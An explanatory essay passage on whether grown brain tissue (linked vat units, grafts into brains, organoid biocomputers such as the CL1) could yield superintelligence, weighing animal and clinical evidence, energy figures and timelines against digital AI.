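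These advantages depend on electrodes that nobody can yet make. The corpus callosum has about 200 million axons by the usual estimate. At 1.7 spikes per second, Karbowski's estimate of the average firing rate in the human brain, they would carry 340 million spikes a second. Identifying one axon among 200 million takes 28 bits, so this traffic would come to about 10 gigabits a second, which an optical fibre could easily carry. But matching the corpus callosum with one electrode per axon would take about 65,000 of the 3,072-electrode devices that Neuralink described in 2019. Inserting the electrodes would also kill neurons, unless the tissue grew around them, and the electrodes would lack the chemical feedback of a synapse.

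Electronics would at least let each unit reuse one set of connections to reach all the others. If each of 250 units had a separate link the size of a corpus callosum (about 200 million axons) to every other unit, each would need about 50 billion channels, more than three times the number of neurons in its cortex. An electronic switching system could send the same 200 million channels to different units as needed, as a telephone exchange does, whereas axons can't be redirected from moment to moment.

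### One mind or a committee

Whether the linked units would form one mind probably depends on how much information they exchange and how they develop. The two halves of a human brain work as one with about 200 million axons between them, only around 1% of the number of neurons in the cortex. So the links between parts of a single mind may not need to be nearly as dense as the wiring inside each part.

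When surgeons cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy, patients still behave mostly as one person in daily life. In laboratory tests, however, they often can't say what they saw if the picture reached only the half of the brain that doesn't control speech. The two halves still share a body, deeper brain structures and years of life as a connected brain, and units grown in separate tanks would share none of these.

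A builder who wanted one mind would therefore probably have to link the units early and train them together. The units could then specialise, with some handling language and others vision or planning, and none would need to be a complete mind. This design is more promising but less certain, because nobody has shown that grown tissue can organise itself this way even within a single unit.

If the units matured first and were connected later, they would probably be more like a group of separate minds, and the links would only help them communicate. With 250 units, each with human ability, the result might resemble a research institute whose staff could share ideas faster than speech allows. It could be very productive, but it would be a superintelligence only if the faster sharing let it do much more than 250 people working together.

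## Adding grown tissue to a living brain

Grafts and vat links both add tissue to an existing mind, so the tissue would only have to become useful to that mind. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen lists serious obstacles to both methods.

### Benson-Tilsen's two proposals

Grafting more than 100 million neurons, or stem cells that will become neurons, would require complex and risky surgery, and nobody knows how to grow high-quality neurons. The neurons' arrangement might also matter, and it is hard to reproduce. Tissue from a donor might solve that, but Benson-Tilsen calls this option more gruesome and potentially risky. The new cells might also fail to join existing circuits. Even cells that joined might add little if long-range communication limits thinking more than the number of neurons does.

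The vat link's main attraction is that tissue outside the body can keep growing. Connecting a brain to a computer instead would require a program whose output helps the brain think, and nobody knows how to write one. Living tissue might find its own role, since neurons seem able to arrange themselves usefully when they connect to other neurons. But electrodes kill neurons and can't carry a synapse's chemical feedback, and someone would still have to grow tissue capable of useful thinking. Benson-Tilsen cites DishBrain as a sign that this isn't out of the question, but DishBrain only got slightly better at Pong, which is weak evidence that grown tissue could contribute to a person's thoughts.

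A graft gets its blood supply from the surrounding brain and forms real synapses with it, but it has to fit in the skull and would be hard to remove. Vat tissue can be any size, and technicians could disconnect a bad batch and try another, but every signal between the tissue and the brain has to pass through electrodes. The animal experiments below test only grafts.

### What a graft has to do

A graft first has to survive, and it has no blood supply when it is implanted. The host's immune system may also attack it, so researchers usually use animals with weakened immunity. A person could receive tissue grown from their own cells, or take drugs that suppress rejection.

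Host blood vessels then have to grow into the tissue to keep its core alive. *Applications of multiphoton microscopy in imaging cerebral and retinal organoids* describes an experiment in which Mansour and colleagues placed organoids in a cavity in the cortex of mice and later injected a red dye into the animals' blood. The dye appeared inside the organoids, so mouse vessels had grown in and were carrying blood. Organoids that already contain vessel cells can aid this process. In *Vascularized human cortical organoids (vOrganoids) model cortical development in vivo*, the vessels of such organoids joined those of the mouse, and more of the grafted cells survived.

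Over the following months, axons grow in both directions and form synapses. This can happen even in adult animals. *Multimodal monitoring of human cortical organoids implanted in mice reveal functional connection* describes organoids implanted in the cortex of adult mice, beneath transparent electrode arrays that allowed imaging with a microscope. When the mice saw a visual stimulus, the organoids responded much as the surrounding cortex did, and the researchers found synapses between human and mouse cells.

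Showing that the host uses the graft is much harder. A graft may respond to a flash of light simply because the host's neurons are driving it. To be useful, the graft must improve the animal's behavior through its own output. The most convincing test would be to silence the graft temporarily and see whether the animal loses an ability.

### Human glia in mice

The clearest report of grafted animals outperforming normal ones comes from a graft of glial cells rather than neurons. In *Forebrain engraftment by human glial progenitor cells enhances synaptic plasticity and learning*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2013) put human glial progenitors into the forebrains of newborn mice. According to *Human astrocytes*, the cells spread through the cortex and the hippocampus, which is important for forming memories, and became astrocytes with the large size and complex shape typical of human ones. *Modeling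 and Targeting Neuroglial Interactions with Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Models* adds that these astrocytes connected with the mouse's own and touched more synapses than mouse astrocytes do.

When the mice grew up, their synapses strengthened more after heavy use, a change that probably underlies much of learning. Science News' *Mice get brain boost from transplanted human tissue* reports that they also did better than normal mice on tests of learning and memory. Control mice that received mouse glial progenitors did not improve, so something about human glia made the difference, not the operation or the extra cells alone.

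This is real enhancement, but it doesn't carry over to people, who already have human astrocytes. *Future think*, a 2015 article on brain augmentation, describes the experiment as borrowing cells from a "more advanced" species. People have no such species to borrow from, so someone would have to design better glia than ours.

Even in mice, more human glia may not mean better learning. *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice* describes mice grafted with human glia carrying a mutation that causes inherited Alzheimer's disease. The mutation made the grafted cells multiply less but was associated with better spatial learning, especially in male mice. The researchers advise caution in interpreting such a complex model, and the same caution seems wise for Han's result.

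### Organoids in newborn rats

In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022) added human neurons to rat brains. They injected one- to two-month-old human organoids into the part of the cortex that handles touch when the rats were three to seven days old and connections to that area were still forming. Two months later, scans showed a graft in 81% of 72 rats. The grafts grew ninefold in three months and eventually made up about a third of the cortex on one side. They did not mix with the rat's tissue. Sergiu Pașca, the team's leader, told Science News for *Clumps of human nerve cells thrived in rat brains* that the graft "pushes the rat cells aside".

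The grafted neurons matured much more than neurons from the same batch that stayed in a dish. Their dendrites were six times as long in total, and they received more signals from other cells. But the tissue had no obvious layers, and it seemed to lack inhibitory neurons.

The grafts received signals from the rat's senses. When the researchers moved a rat's whiskers, about 54% of the human neurons they had identified fired more often, though that was only 13 neurons in three rats. Their activity peaked about two-thirds of a second after the movement. A rat's own cortex starts to respond to a whisker within about a hundredth of a second, so if the graft took part in sensing, it did so slowly.

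Revah and colleagues also tested whether activity in the graft could affect the rat's behaviour. They used organoids whose neurons fire in response to blue light, and ran an optical fibre into the graft. Thirsty rats got water if they licked a spout while the blue light was on, but not while a red light was on. After 15 days, eight of the nine rats had learned to lick when the light was blue. None of nine control rats, whose grafts did not respond to light, learned to do so.

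The human neurons could therefore influence the rat's behaviour. But the experimenters decided when the graft fired, and the rat did the learning. The graft worked like a new sense organ that could send only one signal, and there is no sign that it helped the rat to think.

The rats' behaviour was unchanged on ordinary tests. Revah and colleagues found no problems with movement or memory, and no abnormal brain waves. They were checking for harm, so they could have missed a small benefit. Still, the rats carried a large mass of extra human neurons for months, and nobody reported that they became any cleverer. *Author Correction* (Revah, Gore and colleagues, August 2026) replaced a duplicated image in a figure showing where the graft's axons went, but this doesn't affect the results on behaviour.

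### Mice with an emptied cortex

Human neurons mature slowly, so by the time they are ready to connect, a rodent's own neurons have taken most of the available places. "They're always outcompeted," Pașca told Cottier in *Transplanted human 'mini brains' mesh with mouse minds*. The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids flourish in emptied mouse cortex* (2026) reports that his team next removed this competition by engineering mice to be born with almost no cerebral cortex. The mice also lacked most of the hippocampus, and their brains were about half the normal size.

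The researchers placed four organoids, each with about 100,000 neurons, in the empty space when the mice were 5 to 17 days old. EconoTimes' *Human Grafts Made Up 91.9% of Engineered Mice’s Cortical Tissue* reports that scans showed grafts in 86% of 29 mice after two months. In a group of seven mice, human tissue made up 92% of the volume of the cortex after three months. By then the grafts had grown to about four million neurons, compared with about 14 million in a normal mouse's cortex, and some of their axons had reached the spinal cord.

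The grafted mice were better coordinated in a walking test than mice whose cortex stayed empty. In a Y-shaped maze that tests short-term memory, grafted and normal mice performed better than chance, while mice with an empty cortex did not. In *Mäuse mit Großhirn aus menschlichen Stammzellen* (Knoblich, Helmstaedter and Schäfer, 2026), Knoblich, an organoid researcher in Vienna, concludes that the human cells restored only a small part of the mice's mental abilities. He was also surprised by how little a mouse's behaviour changes when it loses its cortex. This small change makes it hard to measure what a replacement contributes.

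It isn't clear that the graft's neurons were responsible for the mice's performance. The researchers say they haven't shown that these neurons were necessary or sufficient for any particular behaviour. The tissue may have helped by releasing chemicals that support the surviving mouse neurons, or by filling the gap. One group beating chance while another doesn't is also weaker evidence than a clear difference between the two groups. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, Simon Schäfer of the Technical University of Munich says the connections are well documented anatomically but not functionally. The graft's activity still resembled that of developing tissue, and Knoblich compares its cells with those of a second-trimester foetus.

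Human neurons took over the space so thoroughly only after the researchers had emptied it, and a healthy adult's cortex has no such empty space. This may be the experiment's most useful lesson for anyone planning to enlarge a brain.

### Transplants in people

Surgeons have put young neurons into human brains since the 1980s, mainly to treat Parkinson's disease. People with Parkinson's lose cells that supply dopamine to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and their movements become slow and stiff. Early transplants used cells from aborted foetuses. Some patients improved a great deal, and some grafts survived for more than twenty years.

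Controlled trials were more disappointing. In 2001, Curt Freed and colleagues reported on 40 patients, half of whom received only sham surgery. Most of the grafts survived and grew fibres, but after a year the graft patients rated themselves no better overall than the sham-surgery patients did. Younger graft patients moved somewhat better. About 15% of graft patients later developed uncontrolled movements that continued even when doctors reduced or stopped their medication.

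Newer trials use dopamine cells grown from stem cells, which laboratories can produce in large, consistent batches. In 2025, a team in Kyoto reported on seven patients and a team in New York on twelve. Neither team found serious harm from the cells, and scans showed signs of dopamine production. Many patients moved better, but neither trial had a control group, and Parkinson's patients often respond strongly to placebo surgery. Japan conditionally approved the Kyoto treatment in March 2026. In 2025, BlueRock Therapeutics, the company behind the New York treatment, began a trial of about 100 patients that includes a sham-surgery group.

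Another company, Neurona Therapeutics, puts inhibitory neurons into the hippocampus of people with severe epilepsy. Early patients had far fewer seizures, though this trial also lacked a control group.

The new cells in these treatments can help without carrying detailed information or taking part in reasoning. A dopamine neuron can help by releasing dopamine steadily in the right place, and an inhibitory neuron can help by making nearby neurons less active. The trials are good evidence that grown neurons can survive safely in an adult human brain, but only weak evidence that new cortex could take part in thinking.

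### Replacing damaged cortex

Jean Hébert, a neuroscientist who worked for many years at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, wants to replace cortex itself. His plan depends on the cortex's ability to move functions from one area to another, given enough time. When a tumour grows slowly in a language area, for example, other areas sometimes take over and the patient can still speak. A surgeon might therefore replace a small piece of old or damaged cortex with young tissue, wait for the new tissue to take on some functions, and then move on to the next piece.

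In 2023, his group tried the first steps in adult mice. They removed a piece of cortex and filled the hole with cells from the forebrains of mouse embryos. Blood flowed through the new tissue within a week. Within a month its neurons were active, and they responded to visual stimuli. The group did not show that the mice could do anything better as a result.

Hébert joined ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious medical research, in 2024. The agency then set up a programme called Functional Repair of Neocortical Tissue (FRONT) and opened it to applicants in 2025. FRONT aims to make graft tissue from stem cells and implant it to restore abilities lost to strokes, injuries or degenerative disease. The field is still at an early stage. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Next‐Generation Strategies for Neural Repair and Regeneration* that a reliable treatment will need grafts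 to survive long term, connect precisely with the host's circuits and restore function.

Replacement leaves a person with about as much cortex as before, so even complete success would not make anyone superintelligent. But it would settle several of Benson-Tilsen's doubts about grafts by showing that grown tissue can function as cortex in an adult. If a well-funded repair programme can't achieve that, there is little reason to expect an enhancement programme to succeed.

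### Room in an adult skull

Brain repair often involves filling a cavity left by a stroke or injury. In the experiments on adult rodents, researchers created the cavity deliberately. The Scientist's *Human Brain Organoids Transplanted Into Rats Respond to Visual Stimuli* describes how researchers suctioned out a small piece of each rat's visual cortex before inserting an organoid the size of a grain of sand.

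A healthy adult has no such gap. The skull is rigid, and only about 150 ml of fluid surrounds the brain and spinal cord. Extra tissue would first push out some of this fluid and some blood. After that, pressure inside the skull would rise steeply, squeezing the brain and reducing its blood supply.

The table shows how much grey matter a graft would add at the density of human cortex, about 21,000 neurons per milligram. Its IQ estimates use the earlier rule relating brain volume to IQ, with a correlation of 0.24 and the same doubtful assumptions, and also assume that grown tissue works as well as natural tissue.

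| Neurons added | Weight | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5 g | 0.1 IQ points |
| 1 billion | 48 g | 1.3 IQ points |
| 3 billion | 143 g | 4 IQ points |
| 16 billion, as many as the cortex has | 760 g | 21 IQ points |

Benson-Tilsen's minimum of 100 million neurons is about a teaspoonful of tissue. That would fit easily, but the gain predicted by this rule is too small for any test to detect, and a graft large enough to matter would not fit. The rule could underestimate the benefit of a well-placed graft, since damage to a small area can have large effects, but nobody knows where extra neurons would help a healthy person most.

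Growth is another difficulty. If human tissue grew ninefold after surgery, as it did in rats, a graft meant to reach 5 ml would have to start at about half a millilitre and then stop growing at the right size, because a graft that kept growing would in effect be a tumour.

The best argument for a vat link is that it avoids the problem of space. Surgeons could also make room by enlarging the skull, or by operating on a baby whose skull is still growing. Operating on a baby would be closer to the rat experiment, but it would mean risky surgery on a healthy child who can't consent.

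### Closed learning periods

Some kinds of learning are much easier early in life. Cochlear implants often work well for people who lose their hearing as adults, but people born deaf who receive one only as adults usually gain much less, because their brains did not learn to process speech sounds in childhood. Benson-Tilsen suggests that some of these early learning periods may end permanently because the growing brain removes long-range connections it can't later restore.

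This matters more for enhancement than for repair. Before a stroke, the rest of the brain had learned to work with the area that died, and some of the connections to it may survive, so new tissue could in principle take over that area's role. Extra cortex in a healthy adult would have no existing role to take over, so the rest of the brain would have to learn both to send it useful signals and to use its output.

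The windows of high adaptability may not close completely. *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair* reports that many neurons grafted into the visual cortex of adult rodents responded selectively to flashes or striped patterns, so an adult brain can supply new tissue with fairly specific information. Young cells may even make the tissue around them more adaptable. In 2010, Derek Southwell and colleagues put embryonic inhibitory neurons into the visual cortex of young mice, and a second period of high adaptability began after the normal one had ended. The same effect would be very helpful in adult humans, although reopening such a period might also disturb skills that depend on stable connections.

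### Long-range connections

Human neurons have grown long axons surprisingly well in rodents, but a rodent's brain is small. A graft at the front of a human brain might need to reach areas 15 cm away. Damaged nerves in the limbs regrow at about 1 mm a day. An axon growing at that speed could cover the distance in five months, so time is not the main obstacle.

Guiding axons to their targets is a bigger problem. In an embryo, axons follow chemical trails over a few millimetres and then stretch as the brain grows. In an adult, most of those trails have gone, and the white matter contains substances that inhibit axon growth. Surgeons who treat Parkinson's disease work around this by placing dopamine cells in the striatum instead of the midbrain, where these cells are normally found. They can do this because the cells have one main destination. Areas of cortex that contribute to reasoning each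 exchange signals with many distant areas, so no single location would put new tissue next to all of them.

A builder could combine a graft with electrodes, which could carry some of these signals. But if long-range communication is what limits thinking, it might be better to use the electrodes to link existing parts of the brain and leave out the new tissue.

### When bad wiring is worse than none

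A badly connected neuron can do more harm than a missing one. When a neuron dies, the cells it used to signal receive less input, and the brain can often adjust. A badly connected neuron keeps sending signals, and the cells that receive them at first respond as they would to useful ones. This probably explains the uncontrolled movements in Freed's patients, since they appeared only after the new cells had grown. Epilepsy surgery provides similar evidence, because removing a region that starts seizures often stops them, and some patients think more clearly after losing that tissue.

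When Revah's rats were under anaesthesia, the neurons in their grafts fired together in bursts of about half a second, separated by about two seconds of silence. Each burst involved roughly 73% of the neurons recorded. This is worrying because neurons that all fire at once carry little more information than a single neuron. Revah and colleagues don't know whether the pattern is a normal stage of development, which might pass with time, or a result of the missing inhibitory cells.

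However, the rats seemed to tolerate it. The researchers noticed no seizures, and the rats' memory was normal. A brain may be able to weaken connections that aren't useful, in which case a bad graft would more often be useless than seriously harmful. But the tests on rats would not reveal subtle damage to abilities such as judgement or originality, which someone seeking higher intelligence would care about most.

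The vat link is safer in this respect, because its owner could switch it off. A graft could have a switch too, if researchers gave its cells a gene that lets a drug silence them. Researchers could then test whether the graft was helping by giving the person reasoning tests with the graft active and with it silenced.

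## Grown tissue compared with digital AI

Nearly everyone trying to build a superintelligence is using computer chips rather than living tissue. Tissue still has some attractions. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and can learn a new face or word from one or two examples. Human brains are also proof that neurons can support human-level thinking.

By common estimates, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while companies train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, on trillions. Spichak (2026), in *Biocomputing*, reports that Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs thinks biological networks can learn from much less input than AI and cope better with noisy data.

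These strengths belong to whole brains, which have inherited wiring and a body. There is less evidence for grown tissue. Talavera and Ulmann note that Brainoware, the organoid system that identified speakers, needed only 4 rounds of training to predict a chaotic equation about as well as an LSTM, a type of digital network. The LSTM needed 50 rounds to overtake it. But the LSTM had to adjust all its connections, while Brainoware only had to train its readout. Training only the readout is quick with any reservoir, living or not, so the method probably explains much of the difference.

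### A rack of neurons in Singapore

Two companies already offer computing with living neurons. Cortical Labs makes the CL1, the device used in the food-finding experiments. It costs $35,000 to buy or $300 a week to use remotely, according to TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells*. FinalSpark gives researchers access to organoids over the internet and keeps 2,000 to 3,000 of them at its facility, Scientific American reports.

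The most publicised installation is a rack of 20 CL1s at the National University of Singapore's medical school. NUS Medicine (2026) announced it in August with Cortical Labs and DayOne, a data-centre developer. A site in Melbourne already runs 120 CL1s, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026).

Nexithon Technologies puts the number of neurons in a CL1 at about 200,000, while *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026) puts it at about 800,000. The Singapore rack has 20 cultures, so it holds between 4 million and 16 million neurons, at most about a quarter as many as a mouse's brain. The rack is far less capable than a quarter of a mouse's brain, because its cultures are flat and separate, and each has 60 usable electrodes.

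Entrepreneur's *DayOne Moves Biological Computing From Lab to Server Rack in Singapore* describes the rack as a research installation that the partners hope will lead to a commercial data centre. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) puts the technology years or decades away from challenging mainstream computing. Even a thousand CL1s would hold less than 1% as many neurons as one human brain.

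### What the cells use and what the machine uses

The partners' main selling point is energy. NUS Medicine says the rack shows a way to expand AI capacity with much less power. But The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* points out that the announcement gives no figure for the rack's work per watt. Without one, the rack's low power use could just mean that it does little work.

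Zhou and colleagues measured the power use of 67 CL1s over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts. That covers the electronics and the equipment that keeps the cells alive. ChannelLife reports that a rack of 30 units uses 850 to 1,000 watts, a figure some news reports gave for a single unit.

The table compares the CL1 with a human brain and shows the power that 86 billion neurons would need at each rate.

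| System | Neurons | Power | Power per neuron | Power for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 86 billion | 20 W | 0.23 billionths of a watt | 20 W |
| CL1, higher count | 800,000 | 22.7 W | 28 millionths of a watt | 2.4 MW |
| CL1, lower count | 200,000 | 22.7 W | 114 millionths of a watt | 9.8 MW |

Per neuron, a CL1 uses between about 120,000 and 490,000 times as much power as a brain. If its 800,000 neurons each use as much power as a neuron in a brain, together they use about a fifth of a milliwatt, and the pumps, heating and electronics account for more than 99.999% of the total.

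FinalSpark makes a much bolder claim than Cortical Labs. According to The Next Web, the company says its processors use about a million times less energy than digital chips. If each of the 16 organoids on its platform has 100,000 cells, and each cell uses as much power as an average cell in the brain, the organoids together use less than half a milliwatt. But they also need the equipment described in *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan, Kutter and colleagues, 2024), which includes two incubators, pumps that run day and night, a camera for each electrode array, and computers that record 30,000 times a second. One laboratory incubator typically draws tens or hundreds of watts, so the claim can only be about the cells.

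The life-support overhead should matter less as the tissue grows, because one pump can serve far more than 800,000 neurons. If life support for a whole grown brain took a kilowatt, 50 times what the tissue used, the system would still draw less power than an ordinary server rack. The energy argument is therefore strong for a large working brain, which nobody can build, but weak for the devices on sale.

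### Brains and computers on the same scale

The million-fold figure is similar to the top of a range that Talavera and Ulmann calculate for whole brains. Frontier, an American supercomputer, performs 1.353 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second on 24.6 megawatts. Estimates for the brain run from the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second on about 20 watts, which would make it between about 1,000 and a million times as energy-efficient as Frontier.

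The range is so wide mostly because nobody knows much about what a brain computes. Frontier is also a poor proxy for AI hardware, which uses less precise arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ of these less precise operations a second on 700 watts, according to its published specifications. That is 26 times as many operations per watt as Frontier, which cuts the brain's advantage to a factor of between 35 and 35,000. The H100 figure excludes the power used by the rest of the server and its cooling. Zhou and colleagues reject the method altogether, because neurons don't do arithmetic and nobody knows exactly how they process information.

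Comparing finished work avoids this problem. Jordan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's systems used 450 to 600 billion joules a day to produce 100 billion words, and gave this as a reason to look for alternatives such as living neurons. Their estimate works out to 4.5 to 6 joules a word, which is less than the 8 joules a word used by a 20-watt brain when someone speaks 150 words a minute.

This comparison makes it hard to believe that the brain has a million-fold advantage in this kind of work, but it doesn't prove that computers have caught up. The estimate was for a much weaker model than today's, and newer models often write thousands of words of reasoning before a short answer. The brain also handles sight, balance and breathing while a person talks.

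*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argued in 2023 that a digital superintelligence, though possible in principle, was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because it would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. This conclusion depends on how much computation a superintelligence needs, which nobody knows. AI has since become far more capable without coming near that limit on energy.

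The cost of electricity is also a small obstacle compared with the others. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, using one megawatt less for a year would save about $880,000, enough to buy 25 CL1s.

### The energy cost of one move

Tissue and software can be compared on the food-finding task. A CL1 took 6 to 12 seconds over each move, which at 22.7 watts comes to between 136 and 272 joules.

The DQN, the digital learner in that experiment, had eight hidden units. If its only input was the smell reading, choosing a move took fewer than 100 arithmetic operations, and learning from the result took perhaps a few hundred more. At Frontier's efficiency, the energy a CL1 uses for one move would power 7.5 to 15 trillion operations.

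The tissue would still use far more energy than digital AI even without counting life support and electronics. The cultures in this part of the experiment started with about 100,000 neurons. If those cells used energy at the rate of an adult brain, each move would take 0.14 to 0.28 millijoules, enough for 8 to 15 million digital operations.

However, the task is far too easy to show tissue at its best. Most of the neurons' energy would go on staying alive and on activity unrelated to the game. A harder task could favour them. To match Frontier's efficiency, a CL1 would have to do the equivalent of 1.2 trillion computer operations per second. If estimates for the whole brain are divided equally among its neurons, the CL1's 800,000 neurons could do the equivalent of 9 billion to 9 trillion. So a CL1 could beat Frontier only if the higher estimates are right and its neurons work as well as those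 in a brain. Even then, it would fall short of the H100's 32 trillion operations per second on the same power.

### Faster parts and longer distances

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed ten advantages he expected digital minds to have over biological ones, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. Five concern hardware. The most obvious is speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. Bostrom infers that anything a brain does in under a second can take little more than a hundred sequential steps. Brains make up for this by doing many things at once, but some problems can only be solved in sequence.

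A clock cycle does much less than a neuron firing, so the ten-million-fold ratio is a poor measure of the speed of thought. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, a website about the dangers of superintelligence, allows 1,000 computer steps in a row for each firing, which means a digital mind could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. That figure describes what the hardware permits, and present systems are nowhere near it. Language models commonly write tens of words a second, compared with 2.5 for a person talking.

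Signals also travel much faster in a machine. Bostrom calculates how large a mind can be if a signal has to cross it and return within 10 milliseconds. With axons that carry signals at 120 metres a second, the limit is 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic mind could be the size of a dwarf planet. His axon speed is generous, because it is about the fastest of any nerve in the body. At 10 metres a second, the speed of a small myelinated axon, the limit is about 65 cubic centimetres, a twentieth of a human brain.

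Linking separate units of tissue optically would get around part of this limit. It would also give tissue part of another advantage on Bostrom's list, the ability to keep adding hardware. Sotala, who has catalogued the advantages of digital minds, notes that people can't drastically upgrade their brains. A computer's owner can add processors to a working system in an afternoon, but new tissue would have to grow and then learn to work with the rest.

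Bostrom also notes that people can hold only four or five items in mind at once, while a machine can have as much working memory as its owner buys. He cites an estimate that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits. The 2,500 terabytes behind the organoid storage claim is 20 million times as much, which shows how uncertain such figures are. He adds that brains tire within hours and eventually decay. A grown brain would presumably do the same, and Cortical Labs says a CL1 keeps its neurons alive for up to six months.

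In his 2014 article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom concluded that the limits of machines "far exceed those of a biological cortex however far enhanced". This is hard to dispute for speed and size. But a higher limit only means that machines could eventually go further, so tissue could still have reached superintelligence first if it had been easier to develop.

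### Copying, saving and resetting

Bostrom's other advantages come from software, and they matter more to someone who is still trying to make a system work. Jordan and colleagues set out the problem with a short formula. A network turns an input, I, into an output, O, in a way that depends on its connection strengths, S:

O = T(I, S)

Training means finding values of S that bring the output as close as possible to the desired one. In a digital network, S is a list of numbers and the rule T is known, so a program can calculate how each number affects the error and adjust them all. In living tissue, T is unknown and keeps changing, and nobody can set the connections one by one, so the method that trains nearly all modern AI is unavailable. Jordan told Spichak that training is the biggest challenge in biocomputing.

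Nobody can copy S from tissue either. In the food-finding experiments, each new culture had to learn the task for itself, even when the settings came from earlier cultures. Talavera and Ulmann describe organoids as a possible basis for "mortal computers", machines whose software can't be separated from their hardware. When the tissue dies, whatever it has learned is lost. If a grown brain took twenty years to become a brilliant scientist, a second one would take another twenty and might turn out quite different.

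Copying also changes the energy comparison. A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years. Estimates of the energy used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, range from 1,300 megawatt-hours in Talavera and Ulmann's paper to about 10,000 in Jordan's. That would supply 370 to 2,900 brains for their first twenty years. But a company trains a model once and can run any number of copies, so with more than 2,900 copies, the training energy per copy is less than a brain uses in that time, even on the higher estimate. Later models have needed much more energy to train, but they also have far more users.

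Whole brain emulation is the only known proposal for copying a brain in full. Researchers would preserve the brain, slice it, image the slices with microscopes and run a model built from those images on a computer. The copy would be digital, so using this method would mean abandoning tissue.

Researchers can save a digital system at any moment and restart it exactly where it stopped. They can only partly do this with grown tissue. Zhou's team froze neurons in liquid nitrogen about a month into their growth and thawed them when needed. In 2024, Zhicheng Shao's team at Fudan University froze and thawed whole brain organoids, which went on growing and firing. Nobody has shown that tissue still has what it learned after being frozen and thawed, and a large brain would be much harder to freeze evenly than a small organoid.

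They can also go back to an earlier version if training goes wrong, which isn't possible with tissue. Zhou and colleagues had to vary the order of the settings and average results over several cultures, because earlier stimulation might still be affecting a culture. With software, a researcher can start the same network twice, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Bostrom's example is adding neurons to one area of a cortex, which would show whether more tissue makes a better mind. He says this would be easy to try in an emulation and very hard in a living brain.

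Digital minds could also share what they learn. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program updating each other every hour, and working together more smoothly than people because they have the same goal. He adds that sharing memories requires a common format, which early emulations would lack. Linked units of grown tissue would have the same problem, since each would store what it knew in its own way, but they could teach one another as people do.

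The last item on his list is new abilities. People see effortlessly because much of the brain specialises in vision, and a digital mind might have equally specialised parts for engineering or programming. Someone might one day grow such parts from tissue, but nobody knows what wiring they would need. A grown brain could use ordinary software for some of these tasks, as people do.

### Growing time against AI progress

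When Fred Jordan and Martin Kutter founded FinalSpark, they wanted to build a thinking machine from artificial neural networks. Spichak reports that they turned to living neurons because the artificial ones used too much energy and weren't progressing as the founders had hoped. Artificial neural networks then became the basis of large language models.

Digital AI has advanced faster than grown brain tissue. The oldest organoids in Arlotta's laboratory started growing no later than 2021, when GPT-3 was one of the best language models and often got long sums wrong. By the time the results appeared in August 2026, the organoids had aged five years without learning anything. Over the same period, AI systems learned to write and test software for hours without help and to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Digital AI already does much of the work that people hope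 a superintelligence would do, though it does not yet do all of it better than the best humans.

Grown tissue has no comparable record. Thomas Hartung, a Johns Hopkins researcher and one of the founders of organoid intelligence, told Spichak that a biocomputer that learns might need several years of training, which would limit its uses. Even if someone had already solved the problems of blood supply, electrodes and training, a brain that started growing in January 2027 would not be twenty until 2047. In a 2014 article, Bostrom cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. Even on that timetable, which now looks slow, a builder would have time to raise only one brain to the age of twenty.

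Digital AI could still stall before it reaches superintelligence. But its developers can test an idea in days or months and keep what works, so they would probably get past an obstacle sooner than someone who has to wait years for each result.

### Using AI to speed up the biology

AI might shorten the wait. FinalSpark has connected a language model to its platform so that the model can run experiments on organoids, and Jordan says the research was about as good as what people would have done with the same tools. Zhou's team used optimisation software to choose which settings to test. More capable systems might find better ways to grow blood vessels or gentler ways to place electrodes.

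Some of the work can also run in parallel. Zhou's experiments took about 4,000 hours of playing time, which the 120 units in Melbourne could complete in a day and a half. But the neurons first took about 90 days to grow from stem cells. AI would have to speed up their development to remove that delay, and Arlotta raised the risk that this would produce a different brain.

An AI that could solve all these problems would outperform the world's specialists in several fields at once, so it would already be close to superintelligence. Its help might make a grown superintelligence possible, but probably too late for the grown one to be first.

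Bostrom argued in 2014 that enhancing human intelligence would bring machine superintelligence sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still wanted enhancement to come first, so that more competent people would oversee the arrival of machine superintelligence. On that view, adding tissue to people's brains would help people prepare for digital superintelligence, but only if it worked soon.

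### If governments halted AI

A long halt to the development of more powerful AI would give researchers more time to develop grown tissue. The halt would have to last for decades, because one of five or ten years would end before the first large brain had grown up. It would also have to exempt tissue, but governments that stopped AI because they feared superintelligence would have little reason to allow one made of neurons.

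Adding tissue to people might be easier to permit. But a halt to digital AI development would help every slow method of raising intelligence, and grown tissue is not obviously the best of them. Germline engineering, which Benson-Tilsen prefers, also takes about twenty years, but the child's body supplies the blood vessels and wiring, and the child learns through ordinary life.

### Narrow jobs for living tissue

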